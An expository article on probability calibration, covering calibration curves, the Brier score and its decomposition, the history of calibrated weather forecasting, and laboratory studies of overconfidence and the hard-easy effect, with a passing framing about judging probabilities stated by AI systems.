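# Calibration of human forecasters and what it implies for judging probabilities stated by AI systems

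## What a calibration curve shows and how it is drawn

Calibration is how closely the probability a person gives to many statements matches the share of them that prove true. A weather forecaster is calibrated if rain falls on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. Weather forecasts were first checked this way by 1906, and psychologists began testing ordinary people in the 1950s. Researchers have since tested doctors, economists, intelligence analysts and entrants in forecasting tournaments. In the past decade they have also tested language models, the programs behind chatbots, which can attach probabilities to their answers and forecasts.

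Checking calibration matters because people act on the probabilities they are given. A patient deciding whether to have an operation, or a general preparing for a possible attack, can reason carefully from a bad estimate and still make a bad decision.

### One forecast and a thousand

Suppose a forecaster gives a bill a 70% chance of passing, and it fails. The failure does not show that she made a mistake, since she gave failure a 30% chance. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Nor can anyone check her forecast by looking up the true probability. In their review *Calibration of Probabilities*, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) treat a probability as a degree of belief, with no correct value in the world to compare it to.

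A large number of forecasts is another matter. Their example is a judge who gives a probability of 0.7 to each of 10,000 independent statements, of which 25 turn out to be true. Something is plainly wrong with those probabilities, although no single one of them is at fault. A much smaller shortfall would do. Out of 1,000 independent forecasts at 70%, about 700 should come true, and luck would almost never bring the count down to 600. (With ten forecasts, six successes in place of seven mean nothing.)

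Among the statements to which a person gives a certain probability, the share that prove true is called the hit rate. The person is calibrated if, over the long run, her hit rate at every probability equals that probability. She is overconfident if only 70% of the statements she gives an 80% chance are true, and underconfident if 95% are.

### From answers to a curve

A calibration curve is a plot of hit rates against stated probabilities. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe four steps for drawing one:

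1. Collect many probabilities for statements whose truth the researcher knows or will soon learn.
2. Sort them by the probability given, usually in ranges, so that everything from 0.60 to 0.69 goes into one category.
3. Compute the hit rate in each category.
4. Plot each hit rate against the average probability in its category.

Here is an invented record of 200 forecasts by one person, who used only three probabilities:

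| Probability given | Forecasts | Proved true | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 0.8 |

A calibration curve plots stated probability on the horizontal axis and hit rate on the vertical axis, so perfect calibration is the diagonal. This forecaster's middle point lies on it. Her point at 0.9 lies below the diagonal and her point at 0.1 lies above it, which makes her curve flatter than the diagonal. Both errors are overconfidence, because she was too sure that the events at 0.9 would happen and that the events at 0.1 would not. A curve that lies entirely below the diagonal shows a different fault, which is giving too high a probability to likely and unlikely events alike.

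Meteorologists call the same plot a reliability diagram, and they usually also show how often forecasters used each probability, which psychologists often leave out. Wilks (2000), in *Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98*, a study of US seasonal forecasts, does this with a small bar chart inside each diagram. Without the bars, readers can't tell whether a point rests on nine forecasts or nine thousand, or whether a forecaster with a good-looking curve hardly ever left the middle of the scale. Meteorologists call forecasts sharp if they are often close to 0 or 1. Brown (2002), in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, warns that forecasts can be perfectly sharp and very inaccurate.

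Calibration is a property of one person, but most published curves pool the answers of many, because one person seldom answers enough questions for a steady curve. Pooling hides differences between people. It also gives a few trick questions a lot of weight if everyone answers the same short list. Lichtenstein and colleagues give the example of asking whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. If most people confidently pick Ireland, the group will look overconfident however well calibrated it is in general. Researchers can instead average each person's hit rates, but then someone who used a category once counts as much as someone who used it fifty times.

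### What the person has to answer

The shape of a curve depends on the form of the question. Take the subject of absinthe, which is the review's own example.

In a half-range question, the person chooses between two answers, such as whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur, and then gives a probability that the choice is right. That probability has to be at least 50%, because anyone who thinks it lower should have chosen the other answer. The curve therefore covers only the right half of the plot, and overconfidence always appears as a curve below the diagonal. With three possible answers the minimum falls to one in three, with four to one in four, and so on.

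In a full-range question, the researcher gives a statement, such as "absinthe is a precious stone", and the person gives a probability from 0% to 100% that it is true. Forecasts of events usually take this form. Someone who is sure the statement is false says about 2%, so overconfidence appears at both ends of the curve, as it does in the table above.

Full-range answers can be converted into half-range ones, because a 10% chance that something will happen is a 90% chance that it won't. The 200 forecasts then become 100 picks at 90%, of which 80 are right, and 100 picks at 50%, of which 50 are right. Average confidence is 70% and 65% of the picks are right, so the forecaster is overconfident by five points. In the full-range version, the average forecast is 50% and half the events happened. Comparing those averages shows no error, because her forecasts that were too high cancel out those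 that were too low.

Interval questions ask about a number, such as the population of Brazil, the cost of a project or the date of an event. The person gives a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability, such as 90%. Researchers often ask for the two ends of the range separately. They ask for a value so low that there is only a 1% chance the truth lies below it, and one so high that there is only a 1% chance the truth lies above it, which together make a 98% range. Researchers then count how many ranges contain the true value. If far fewer than 98% do, the ranges are too narrow, which is called overprecision.

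Ranges given at one confidence level provide only one point on a calibration curve, so drawing the whole curve requires ranges at several levels. Counting how many ranges contain the true value can also make someone who knows nothing look well calibrated. A person asked for ten 90% ranges could give nine that are absurdly wide and one that is certain to miss, and would score exactly 90%.

### The Brier score

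Comparing two forecasters takes a number as well as a curve. The meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced the most widely used one in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He wanted a score that would stop forecasters from "playing the system", meaning forecasting whatever would earn a good mark instead of what they thought would happen.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.9 costs 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower is better: 0 is perfect, and 1 is the score of someone who is always certain and always wrong. For the 200 forecasts, the groups at 0.1 and 0.9 cost 8.5 each and the group at 0.5 costs 25, which makes 42 in all and a Brier score of 42/200 = 0.21. (Brier's own version adds up the squared errors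 for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives figures twice as large as today's. Readers of old papers need to know which one they have in front of them.)

Why square the difference? Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and announces p. Her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

and this is smallest when p = q. If she believes 70% and says 70%, she expects a score of 0.21. If she says 90% she expects 0.25, and if she says 100% she expects 0.30. A score with this property, on which forecasters can expect to do best by reporting what they believe, is a proper scoring rule. The plain difference without the square lacks the property. On that score the same forecaster would expect 0.42 for an honest 70% and 0.30 for a false 100%, so she would do well to exaggerate. Under the squared score, Brier wrote, a forecaster who puts down only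 zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself". There are other proper rules, the logarithmic score among them.

### Splitting the score in three

Two forecasters can have the same Brier score for quite different reasons. The meteorologist Allan Murphy separated the reasons in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). In words, his split is:

Brier score = base-rate uncertainty + calibration term − resolution

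Write b for the base rate, meaning the share of all the events that happened. For each category k, write n for the number of forecasts, p for the probability given and h for the hit rate, and let N be the total number of forecasts. Then

- base-rate uncertainty = b(1 − b)
- calibration term = (1/N) Σ n(p − h)²
- resolution = (1/N) Σ n(h − b)²

The first part depends only on the events, so forecasters can't affect it. It is largest when half of the events happen. The calibration term is the average squared distance of the curve from the diagonal. Resolution measures how far the hit rates spread from the base rate, and so how well the forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones. It is subtracted because higher resolution improves the score.

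In the example the base rate is 0.5, so the uncertainty is 0.25. The hit rates at 0.1 and 0.9 each differ from the stated probability by 0.1, and these two categories together contain half the forecasts, so the calibration term is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. Both hit rates differ from the base rate by 0.3, so resolution is 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045. The sum is 0.25 + 0.005 − 0.045 = 0.21, as before.

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gets the three parts without the algebra. The first step is to replace every forecast with the hit rate of its category, so that 0.1 becomes 0.2 and 0.9 becomes 0.8. This is recalibration, an adjustment of stated probabilities by a rule fitted to the past record. The recalibrated forecasts score 0.205, and the improvement of 0.005 is the calibration term. The second step is to replace every forecast with the base rate, which scores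 0.25. The recalibrated forecasts beat that by 0.045, which is the resolution. The calibration term is therefore what the forecaster loses by putting the wrong numbers on her categories, and resolution is what she gains by sorting the events into categories at all. The parts add up exactly only when all the forecasts in a category are the same, so grouping 0.61 with 0.69 leaves a small remainder. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that other proper scores split in the same way.

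The base-rate part of the score can mislead anyone who compares forecasters on different questions. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, imagines two doctors who estimate whether patients have a disease. Doctor A scores 0.13 and Doctor B scores 0.23, so A looks far better, since lower is better. But only 10% of A's patients had the disease, against 45% of B's, and base-rate uncertainty contributes 0.09 to A's score and about 0.25 to B's. Without that part, A did 0.04 worse than someone who gave every patient the base rate, while B did 0.0175 better, so B is the more skilled doctor despite the worse total score.

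The split also depends on the form of the question. If we turn the 200 forecasts into half-range picks again, the Brier score is still 0.21 and the calibration term is still 0.005, but uncertainty falls to 0.2275 and resolution to 0.0225. The base rate is now the share of right picks, 65%, so it reflects what the person knows. In a full-range quiz on mixed subjects, the base rate reflects little more than how many true statements the researcher happened to write.

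### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster who says 0.5 for each of the 200 events is perfectly calibrated, because half of them happen. His curve is a single point on the diagonal and his calibration term is zero. His resolution is also zero, because his forecasts don't distinguish the events that happen from those that don't. His Brier score is 0.25, worse than that of the overconfident forecaster in the table. In a forecasting study that Yates reports, participants tended to say 0.5 when they felt they knew little about an event. When the base rate is far from one half, choosing a well-calibrated constant forecast takes some knowledge. A banker could give a sensible constant probability that a personal loan will go unpaid, but most other people could not.

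A forecaster can also be very badly calibrated and still informative. Suppose she says 0.1 before every event that happens and 0.9 before every event that does not. Her Brier score is 0.81, but she separates the two kinds of event perfectly, and a listener who knew to reverse her numbers could tell which events would happen. Someone who has a forecaster's record can often correct bad calibration in this way. Nobody can do the same for the man who always says 0.5, because his forecasts don't distinguish events that happen from events that don't.

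We can therefore learn little about how useful a forecaster is from a calibration figure alone. Yates thought that researchers of his day focused on calibration, perhaps neglecting more important qualities. Lichtenstein and colleagues also warned that trainees who are scored only on calibration can learn to give the base rate every time. Their remedy was to show trainees the separate parts of the score.

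### Expected calibration error and its ancestors

Machine-learning researchers commonly summarise a calibration curve by the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probability and hit rate, with each category weighted by the number of statements in it: (1/N) Σ n|p − h|. For the 200 forecasts, the gaps are 0.1, 0 and 0.1, and their weighted average is 0.05. This is easier to interpret than Murphy's calibration term because it is the average error in the stated probabilities, here five percentage points.

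Psychologists had measures like the expected calibration error sixty years ago. *Realism of confidence judgments* (Adams and Adams, 1961) proposed measuring how realistic a person's confidence is with an absolute discrepancy score, which also averages the gaps between confidence and hit rate. As Lichtenstein and colleagues restate the formula, it appears to weight each category by the square root of the number of answers in it, which gives rarely used categories more influence. On the 200 forecasts, that score would be 0.059 instead of 0.05. In 1962, the psychologist Stuart Oskamp used a score named "appropriateness of confidence", which weights the gaps by the number of answers and has the same formula as the expected calibration error.

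The measure is zero for the man who always says 0.5, so it is not a proper scoring rule, and forecasters can lower their figure by giving up resolution. It does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. It also depends on the choice of categories. If all 200 forecasts go into one category, the average forecast and the hit rate are both 0.5, and the measured error is zero.

Nickerson and McGoldrick (1965), in *Confidence Ratings and Level of Performance on a Judgmental Task*, gave 96 people 100 questions each. Each question named four states, and participants picked the largest by area and rated their confidence on a five-step scale from "pure guess" to certainty. The researchers treated the steps as probabilities from 25% to 100% and compared the 24 people with the most right answers (64% on average) with the 24 who had the fewest (33%, not far above chance). Average confidence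 exceeded the share of right answers by 11.6 points in the better group and 29.8 points in the worse one. The absolute discrepancy score was 22.4 for the better group and 33.5 for the worse one.

A measured difference in calibration can partly reflect a difference in knowledge, even though the two are separate by definition. Nickerson and McGoldrick were therefore wary of concluding that people who know more also judge their knowledge better. They described two people who draw their confidence ratings out of a hat, one of whom knows much more than the other. Neither has any insight into which answers are right, but if the random ratings are too high for both, they are closer to correct for the person with more right answers, who gets the better discrepancy score. When the researchers looked instead at how much accuracy rose with each step up in confidence, the real groups of more and less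 knowledgeable people were similar, with a possible difference only at the top step.

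## Weather forecasters, 1906 to the 1980s

In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the Government Astronomer for Western Australia, proposed that every weather forecast should carry a single number for the forecaster's confidence in it. He had tried this on 1,951 predictions, and Lichtenstein and colleagues give the results for three of his weights:

| Weight | Cooke's description | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
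| 5 | "almost certain to be verified" | 98.5% |
| 4 | "normal probability" | 93.8% |
| 3 | "doubtful" | 78.7% |

These counts do not show whether Cooke was overconfident, because a weight of 4 did not stand for any particular percentage. They do show that he could tell his safer forecasts from his riskier ones. A reader who knew the counts could also interpret the weights, taking "doubtful" to mean nearly four chances in five. Cooke's papers were long considered the first explicit treatment of uncertainty in weather forecasting, but Murphy (1998), in *The early history of probability forecasts*, reports that parts of the reasoning are older.

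By 1920 the US Weather Bureau's office in Roswell, New Mexico, where Cleve Hallenbeck worked, was issuing numerical rain probabilities for the Pecos Valley. Unlike Cooke's weights, percentages can be checked for calibration. Most forecasters still used words, and used them inconsistently. Some used "chance" for a probability of 50% and others for one below 20%. Many forecast either rain or no rain to avoid criticism, even when they could not know which would happen.

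Yes-or-no forecasts were also hard to score well. If an office counts how often its forecasters are right about rain, a forecaster who thinks the chance of rain is 40% does best to forecast a dry day. A builder who would have covered his concrete at 40% then never hears of the risk. If the office counts a missed shower as worse than a false alarm, the same forecaster may do best to forecast rain. Brier's 1950 paper proposed that forecasters state the probability itself and be scored on its squared error, which gives them no reason to report a probability other than the one they believe.

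Early trials of such forecasts, reviewed by Lichtenstein and colleagues, gave mixed results. In 1951 Williams had eight Weather Bureau forecasters in Salt Lake City attach a probability of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0 to 12-hour forecasts of precipitation. Over 1,095 forecasts, their probabilities were too high across most of the scale. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected a natural form of hedging, since people complain more about getting wet without an umbrella than about carrying one on a dry day. In 1962 Root found overconfidence at both ends of the scale in 4,138 precipitation forecasts. Sanders had better results in 1958 with 12,635 forecasts of many kinds of event, including wind direction, visibility and thunderstorms.

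### The nationwide rain forecasts

The Travelers Weather Service in Hartford, Connecticut, began publishing rain probabilities in 1955. Winkler and Murphy (1975) report in *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* that government forecasters were doing the same in Los Angeles by 1956 and in San Francisco by 1957. In 1965 the government service, soon to be renamed the National Weather Service, began including statements such as "the probability of precipitation today is 30%" in its public forecasts nationwide.

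Precipitation here means at least 0.01 inch of rain or melted snow during the forecast period. The official probability is an average over the forecast area of the chance at each point, although the service normally checked it at a single rain gauge. If there are K points and p is the chance of rain at each, the forecast is

(1/K) Σ p

and this is also the share of the area that should expect rain. A listener who takes "30%" to mean that about 30% of the city will get wet, on average over many such forecasts, has therefore misread the definition without getting the wrong number. Someone who takes it as the chance of rain *somewhere* in the city does get the wrong number. That chance is at least as high as the chance at the wettest point, and it can be much higher.

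Many forecasters were unsure of the definition themselves. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler, a researcher at Indiana University's business school, surveyed them in 1972. Of the 689 who replied, only 40% preferred the official definition, while 36% preferred the chance of rain somewhere in the area.

Small differences in the definition of the event can move a whole calibration curve. In one year of Hartford forecasts, it was unclear whether the forecasters had meant to count a "trace" of precipitation (less than 0.01 inch). Lichtenstein and colleagues show the data both ways. The probabilities for six-hour periods were very well calibrated if traces counted and too high if they did not. Those for 12-hour periods were too low if traces counted and very well calibrated if they did not.

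The best evidence from the nationwide programme covers April 1967 to March 1968. Lichtenstein and colleagues plot a quarter of the data, with more than 16,800 forecasts behind each curve, and say that the rest look much the same. For the period immediately after the forecast, the average gap between stated probability and hit rate was only three percentage points. Calibration worsened as forecasters looked further ahead, but the average gap was still only five points for the third period. The curve for that period looks worse than the average suggests because its largest gaps are at high probabilities. Forecasters seldom used these so far ahead because they had less information.

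The National Weather Service judged its local offices by how much their forecasts improved on climatology, which means always giving the long-run frequency of rain. Polger's *National Weather Service Public Forecast Verification Summary April 1978 to March 1982* reports this improvement as a percentage reduction in Brier score. A forecaster who always gives the long-run frequency scores zero. If that frequency matches the base rate for the period, then under Murphy's decomposition the improvement equals resolution minus the calibration term, divided by the base-rate uncertainty.

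Local forecasters could consult guidance from the National Meteorological Center, the service's central office for forecasts. Dallavalle (2020), in *Post-Processing Weather Prediction Model Output in the United States National Weather Service*, records that this guidance was based on human judgement until January 1972, when a statistical product replaced it. The statistical method began with a computer model of the atmosphere. If the model predicted a relative humidity of 80%, for instance, the method looked up how often measurable precipitation had followed that prediction. The guidance thus included a form of recalibration. The official summary for *National Weather Service public forecast verification summary, April 1973 to March 1978* (1981) reports that local forecasters still did better than the guidance on temperature and precipitation nationwide, though their margin generally shrank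 over the five years.

Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, reviewed operational and experimental work in the United States and concluded that forecasters could give well-calibrated probabilities for both precipitation and temperature. There was much less evidence on temperature, and it was less consistently good.

### Temperature ranges

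Because temperature is a number, a forecaster has to express uncertainty about it with an interval. In *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, Murphy and Winkler (1974) had four forecasters in Denver do this whenever they were on public forecasting duty between August 1972 and March 1973. The four had forecast weather for an average of 26 years and had used probabilities for four to eight years. Before the experiment, they received long written instructions and made practice forecasts.

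Two of the forecasters built their ranges by repeatedly splitting the possible temperatures into equally likely parts. Suppose a forecaster thinks tomorrow's high is as likely to be above 60°F as below it. He then splits the lower half, perhaps at 57°F, so that a high below 57°F is as likely as one between 57°F and 60°F. He splits the part below 57°F again, at 54°F, and splits the upper half the same way, at 63°F and 66°F. He therefore gives the range from 57°F to 63°F a 50% chance of containing the high, and the range from 54°F to 66°F a 75% chance. The two forecasters checked their ranges by asking themselves whether the high was as likely to fall inside the narrow range as outside it, and three times as likely to fall inside the wide range as outside it.

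The other two forecasters also began with a middle temperature, but then had to give probabilities for ranges of a fixed width around it, one of 5°F and one of 9°F. The two methods gave quite different results, which Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*, set out:

| Range | Forecasts | Probability | Share of temperatures inside |
|---|---|---|---|
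| Forecaster sets the width | 132 | 50% | 45% |
| Forecaster sets the width | 132 | 75% | 73% |
| 5°F wide | 122 | 60% on average | 46% |
| 9°F wide | 122 | 80% on average | 66% |

The forecasters who set their own widths were almost perfectly calibrated, and the errors in their two rows are small enough to be luck. The other two forecasters were overconfident by 14 percentage points at both widths. The temperature fell inside their 9°F range 62% of the time, whether they had said 70% or 80%. They were certain of that range on 13 occasions and were right on 12 of them.

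Poor knowledge of the weather does not explain the difference. The overconfident pair's middle temperatures missed by 3.6°F on average, slightly less than the 3.8°F average for all four forecasters. Middle temperatures taken from the previous five years' records would have missed by 8.9°F. The difference may come from how the question was asked, since judging whether two outcomes are equally likely is easier than putting a number on a range someone else has chosen. But only two forecasters used each method, and none used both, so the difference could also come from the forecasters themselves.

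### Explanations for the good record

The rain forecasts prove that people can give thousands of calibrated probabilities in the course of ordinary work, but they do not show what made this possible. The forecasters predicted the same event day after day, soon learned the outcome, could consult central guidance and were used to giving numbers. Nobody removed these advantages one at a time to see when calibration failed, though some of the studies come close enough to such a test to rule out the simpler explanations.

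Statistical guidance is the easiest explanation for good calibration to discount, because the nationwide rain forecasts of 1967–68 were already well calibrated and the national statistical product arrived only in 1972. Murphy and Winkler tested the influence of guidance during the winter of 1972–73, with nine forecasters in Great Falls, Montana, and six in Seattle. Each forecaster looked at everything except the guidance, wrote down probabilities of rain, then looked at the guidance and wrote them down again. In Seattle the guidance gave an average probability of 43%, but the forecasters' average barely moved, from 34.9% to 35.1%. Brier scores improved slightly in Great Falls, where the guidance was better than the forecasters, and got slightly worse in Seattle, where it was not. Murphy and Winkler warned that the design would understate the effect of the guidance, because forecasters saw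 it only after they had made up their minds. The experiment still shows that the forecasters could do nearly as well without the guidance.

Murphy attributed the good record largely to practice. He told Lichtenstein and colleagues in 1976 that forecasters had gained experience with probabilities over the years. He also said that the nationwide data came from their real work, while some of the poorer results came from experiments or from events they did not usually forecast in numbers. This fits the contrast between the 1951 results from Salt Lake City and the 1967 results from the whole country.

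Accumulated experience explains the results from Great Falls and Seattle less well. Lichtenstein and colleagues pooled all 7,188 probabilities from that experiment and found that they were too high, much as in Salt Lake City two decades earlier. These forecasts came five years after the excellent nationwide ones, so a lack of accumulated experience can hardly be the reason. The setting was not wholly artificial either, since Murphy and Winkler assumed that the second set of probabilities matched the official forecasts. Chance may have played a part. Forecasts for neighbouring towns on the same day share the same weather, so 7,188 forecasts from two offices in one winter contain less information than the same number of independent forecasts.

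An experiment in St. Louis shows that good calibration on one kind of forecast may not carry over to another. During the same winter, 14 forecasters gave their usual average probability of rain for the metropolitan area, along with the probability of rain at each of five gauges and at one or more of 20 gauges. Winkler and Murphy found that the usual forecasts and those for single gauges were well calibrated, but the probabilities of rain at one or more of the 20 gauges were considerably too low.

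The forecasters usually gave too low a probability of rain at one or more gauges. If the chance of rain is 20% at each of 20 gauges, the chance of rain at one or more of them is 20% only if rain always falls on all of them or none. If the gauges were independent, it would be 1 − 0.8²⁰, or nearly 99%. The true chance is somewhere between the two. On 89% of occasions, the forecasters repeated the highest probability they had given for any of the five single gauges. On another 8% they gave a lower one, although rain at one or more gauges can't be less likely than rain at any one of them.

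The forecasters were therefore calibrated for one event but not for another that differed only in its definition, even though both forecasts covered the same rain on the same days. Being well calibrated for the first event had not made them good at judging probabilities in general. It is less clear why they did worse on the new event. They had no practice with it, and they probably had no quick way to learn about rain at all 20 gauges, since even the researchers had to wait for those records. They may also have misunderstood what the question asked for.

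The forecasts that Sanders collected in 1958 suggest that forecasters can be well calibrated without predicting the same event every day. The forecasts covered about ten kinds of event, including several for which forecasters did not normally give probabilities, and were still better calibrated than those in the Salt Lake City trial. However, Sanders's curve pools all the events, so probabilities that were too high for gusts could have cancelled out others that were too low for cloud.

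A forecaster relying on memory gets little of the fast feedback that seems the most natural explanation for good calibration. The busiest forecaster in St. Louis worked 53 of the experiment's shifts in a winter and made 159 forecasts of each kind. The average probability was only about 22%, so high probabilities must have been fairly rare. A handful of forecasts at 70% could not show him that his 70% should have been 60%. For that he would need a tally kept over years, or one that the office kept for him. Such tallies existed by 1967, when Lawrence Hughes of the service's Central Region wrote a memorandum on using its verification printout to improve rain probabilities.

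Rare storms are one of the exceptions to the good record, and they make it even harder to learn from outcomes. If a kind of storm comes on one day in a hundred, an office sees three or four a year. A forecaster who says 10% when the chance is really 5% could do so for a long time before anyone could detect the error from the number of storms.

Forecasters also have reasons to state probabilities that differ from what they believe. *Probability Forecasts* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974) summarises the 1972 survey, in which about half of the forecasters said they were influenced by how they thought the public read the numbers. As a result, some moved their probabilities towards 0% or 100%, and others moved them towards the long-run frequency. The first habit makes forecasts look overconfident and the second makes them look underconfident, whatever the forecaster privately thinks.

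Commercial and television forecasters may face pressure mostly to overstate the chance of rain. Bickel and Kim later reported that such services do overstate it, a fault known as wet bias. These services issue rain forecasts every day and can easily check the outcomes, so repetition and fast feedback do not guarantee calibration. The umbrella explanation that Lichtenstein and colleagues offered for Salt Lake City would fit here too, because viewers forgive a dry day more readily than a soaking. Government forecasters face the same viewers, but exaggerating the chance of rain worsens their average Brier scores.

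## Laboratory tests with general-knowledge questions, 1957 to 1982

A weather forecaster needs months or years to build a record long enough to check. Psychologists collected judgements faster by asking people about facts that anyone could look up, such as whether the Suez Canal is longer than the Panama Canal. In one study, volunteers in Oregon answered 200 questions and completed a second task within an hour and a half. The researchers already had the answers, so they could score every judgement immediately, and they could choose how hard to make the questions.

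The drawback of general-knowledge questions was that researchers were no longer testing forecasts. Someone who says how sure she is that one canal is longer than another is judging her own knowledge, and she might do that badly but still give sensible probabilities of rain. Most of the experiments relied on the assumption that the two kinds of judgement are alike, and the main test of that assumption came only in 1982.

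### The first experiments

In 1957 the psychologist J. K. Adams showed 40 words to ten people, flashing each word ten times in a row with more light each time. After each flash, they wrote down the word they thought they had seen and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Adams defined a rating of 70 to mean that they expected 70% of the answers with that rating to be right. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that the participants were grossly underconfident along the whole scale. They may have avoided high ratings because they knew they would get a clearer look at the same word.

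Oskamp's experiment of 1962 was closer to professional work. He used 200 profiles from a personality questionnaire, half of them from psychiatric patients at a veterans' hospital and half from patients with purely medical complaints. The judges were 28 undergraduates, 23 trainee clinical psychologists and 21 experienced ones. They decided which kind of patient each profile came from and stated the probability, from 50% to 100%, that they were right. All three groups were overconfident overall. On their first attempt the undergraduates got 70% right with an average confidence of 78%. On the easiest profiles, however, the judges were underconfident and got 87% right with an average confidence of 83%.

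In a 1965 study, Oskamp found that giving judges more material about a case raised their confidence more than their accuracy. Later researchers mostly did not build on earlier work. Lichtenstein and colleagues found that none of the other authors they reviewed had cited Oskamp or the early papers by Adams and Adams.

### Hard and easy questions

In 1960 Clarke played five words, mixed with noise, to five listeners and asked them to identify each word and rate their confidence. When he pooled the results for all the words, every listener looked well calibrated. On individual words, they tended to be overconfident when the word was hard to make out and underconfident when it was clearer. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, in which people are overconfident on hard sets of questions and less overconfident, or underconfident, on easy ones.

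In *Do Those Who Know More Also Know More about How Much They Know?* (1977), Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff studied the effect with half-range questions. They began with two nearly impossible tasks. Some people guessed whether a European or an Asian child had drawn a sketch, and others guessed from a chart whether a stock would be up or down three weeks later. Participants got 53% of the sketches and 47% of the stocks right, and their confidence was unrelated to whether they were right. In another task, people who had studied ten labelled samples of European and American handwriting identified 71% of new samples correctly. They were much better calibrated than people who had studied unlabelled samples, who identified 51% correctly.

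General-knowledge questions produced the full hard-easy effect. These questions came from one long test, so the mixture itself might have caused the effect. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff therefore gave 50 hard questions to 48 people and 50 easy ones to another 45, and got essentially the same curves. Two invented records of 100 answers each show their general shape:

| Confidence | Hard test: answers | Hard test: hit rate | Easy test: answers | Easy test: hit rate |
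|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 50% | 20 | 60% |
| 75% | 40 | 60% | 40 | 85% |
| 100% | 20 | 75% | 40 | 95% |

The hard curve starts on the diagonal and falls further below it as confidence rises. The easy curve lies above the diagonal until it reaches 100%, the highest possible hit rate. Average confidence is 70% on the hard test, with 59 answers right, and 80% on the easy test, with 84 right. This person noticed that the second test was easier and claimed certainty twice as often, but her average confidence rose by 10 points while her accuracy rose by 25.

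Real participants behaved much like this. Across 16 of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments and parts of experiments, average confidence had a correlation of 0.91 with accuracy. But average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%, while the share of right answers ranged from 43% to 92%.

Sorting questions by how many people got them right exaggerates the effect. Some questions look easy partly because of lucky guesses, which raise the hit rate without raising confidence. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff avoided this in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980) by fixing the difficulty of 500 questions in advance. Each question compared two numbers, such as the populations of Las Vegas and Miami, and the half with the largest ratios between the two numbers counted as easy. Participants got 81% of the easy questions and 58% of the hard ones right, and the effect still appeared.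 Of the 12 people with no training in probabilities, ten were underconfident on the easy questions, though the group was overconfident overall. On average, their confidence rose only 37% as much as their accuracy. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated from these results that such people would be neither overconfident nor underconfident on a test where they got about 78% right. An experimenter could therefore produce overconfidence, underconfidence or neither by choosing the questions.

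People were no better calibrated on a subject they knew well. Psychology graduate students answered 50 questions about psychology and 50 on general topics, got 76% right on both, and had similar calibration curves. On questions matched for difficulty, graduate students were only slightly better calibrated than the usual volunteers, who were mostly undergraduates.

The hard-easy effect complicates comparisons of facts with forecasts. One study seemed to find less overconfidence about future events than about past ones, but its future events were also easier. In 1982 Fischhoff and MacGregor reported three experiments in which people predicted the results of elections, sports matches and other events of the coming month. They compared these predictions with earlier answers to factual questions of similar difficulty. *The Psychology of Confidence*, Perceptronics' final report on the research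 programme that included the experiments, records almost no difference in calibration, though slightly more people avoided claiming complete certainty about the future. The result supports using factual questions to study forecasting, but only for events a few weeks away. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* cites a later study, by David Ronis and Frank Yates (1987), as evidence that general-knowledge questions produce relatively high overconfidence.

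Forecasts had also produced one of the best calibration curves in the early literature. Fischhoff and Beyth (1975) asked 150 Israeli students for the probabilities of 15 possible outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Mao. The students had no experience with probabilities or expertise in foreign affairs. Their curve was very close to the diagonal, apart from a dip at 70% and errors at both ends, and Lichtenstein and colleagues could not explain why.

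### People who say they are certain

*The Effects of Gender and Instructions on Calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1981) reports a typical result for general-knowledge questions. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave 200 questions to 71 people, who got about 64% right with an average confidence of about 74%. All but five were overconfident. Men were more confident than women but got more answers right, so both groups were overconfident by the same ten points. Men said they were certain of 31% of their answers, and 16% of those were wrong. Women said they were certain of 22%, and 19% of those were wrong.

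About half of the participants read three pages of instructions that explained calibration and included two worked examples. They did no better than those who received a few paragraphs, so the errors probably didn't come from misunderstanding the scale.

*Knowing with Certainty* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1977) examined extreme confidence. When people gave an answer a probability of 100%, they were wrong about 20% of the time, according to the summary in *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980). Perhaps some of them felt 97% sure and rounded up. Odds make it easier to distinguish between high probabilities, since 99% is 99 to 1 and 99.9% is 999 to 1, but people who answered in odds were overconfident too.

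The participants were also willing to bet money on the answers they had called certain, which suggests they did feel certain. Someone who is certain could accept a bet at any odds, but someone who is wrong 20% of the time should refuse any bet on which she could lose more than four times what she could win.

Other studies show that whether certainty is justified depends on the subject. In 1974 Sieber had 20 students give a probability for each of the four answers to every question in a classroom exam. They put all the probability on one answer in 77% of cases, and were right in 98.7% of those. In a 1972 stock-market study, participants divided their probability among five possible price movements. They put it all on one movement only 40 times in 7,896, and were right in 12 of those 40.

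### Ranges that are too narrow

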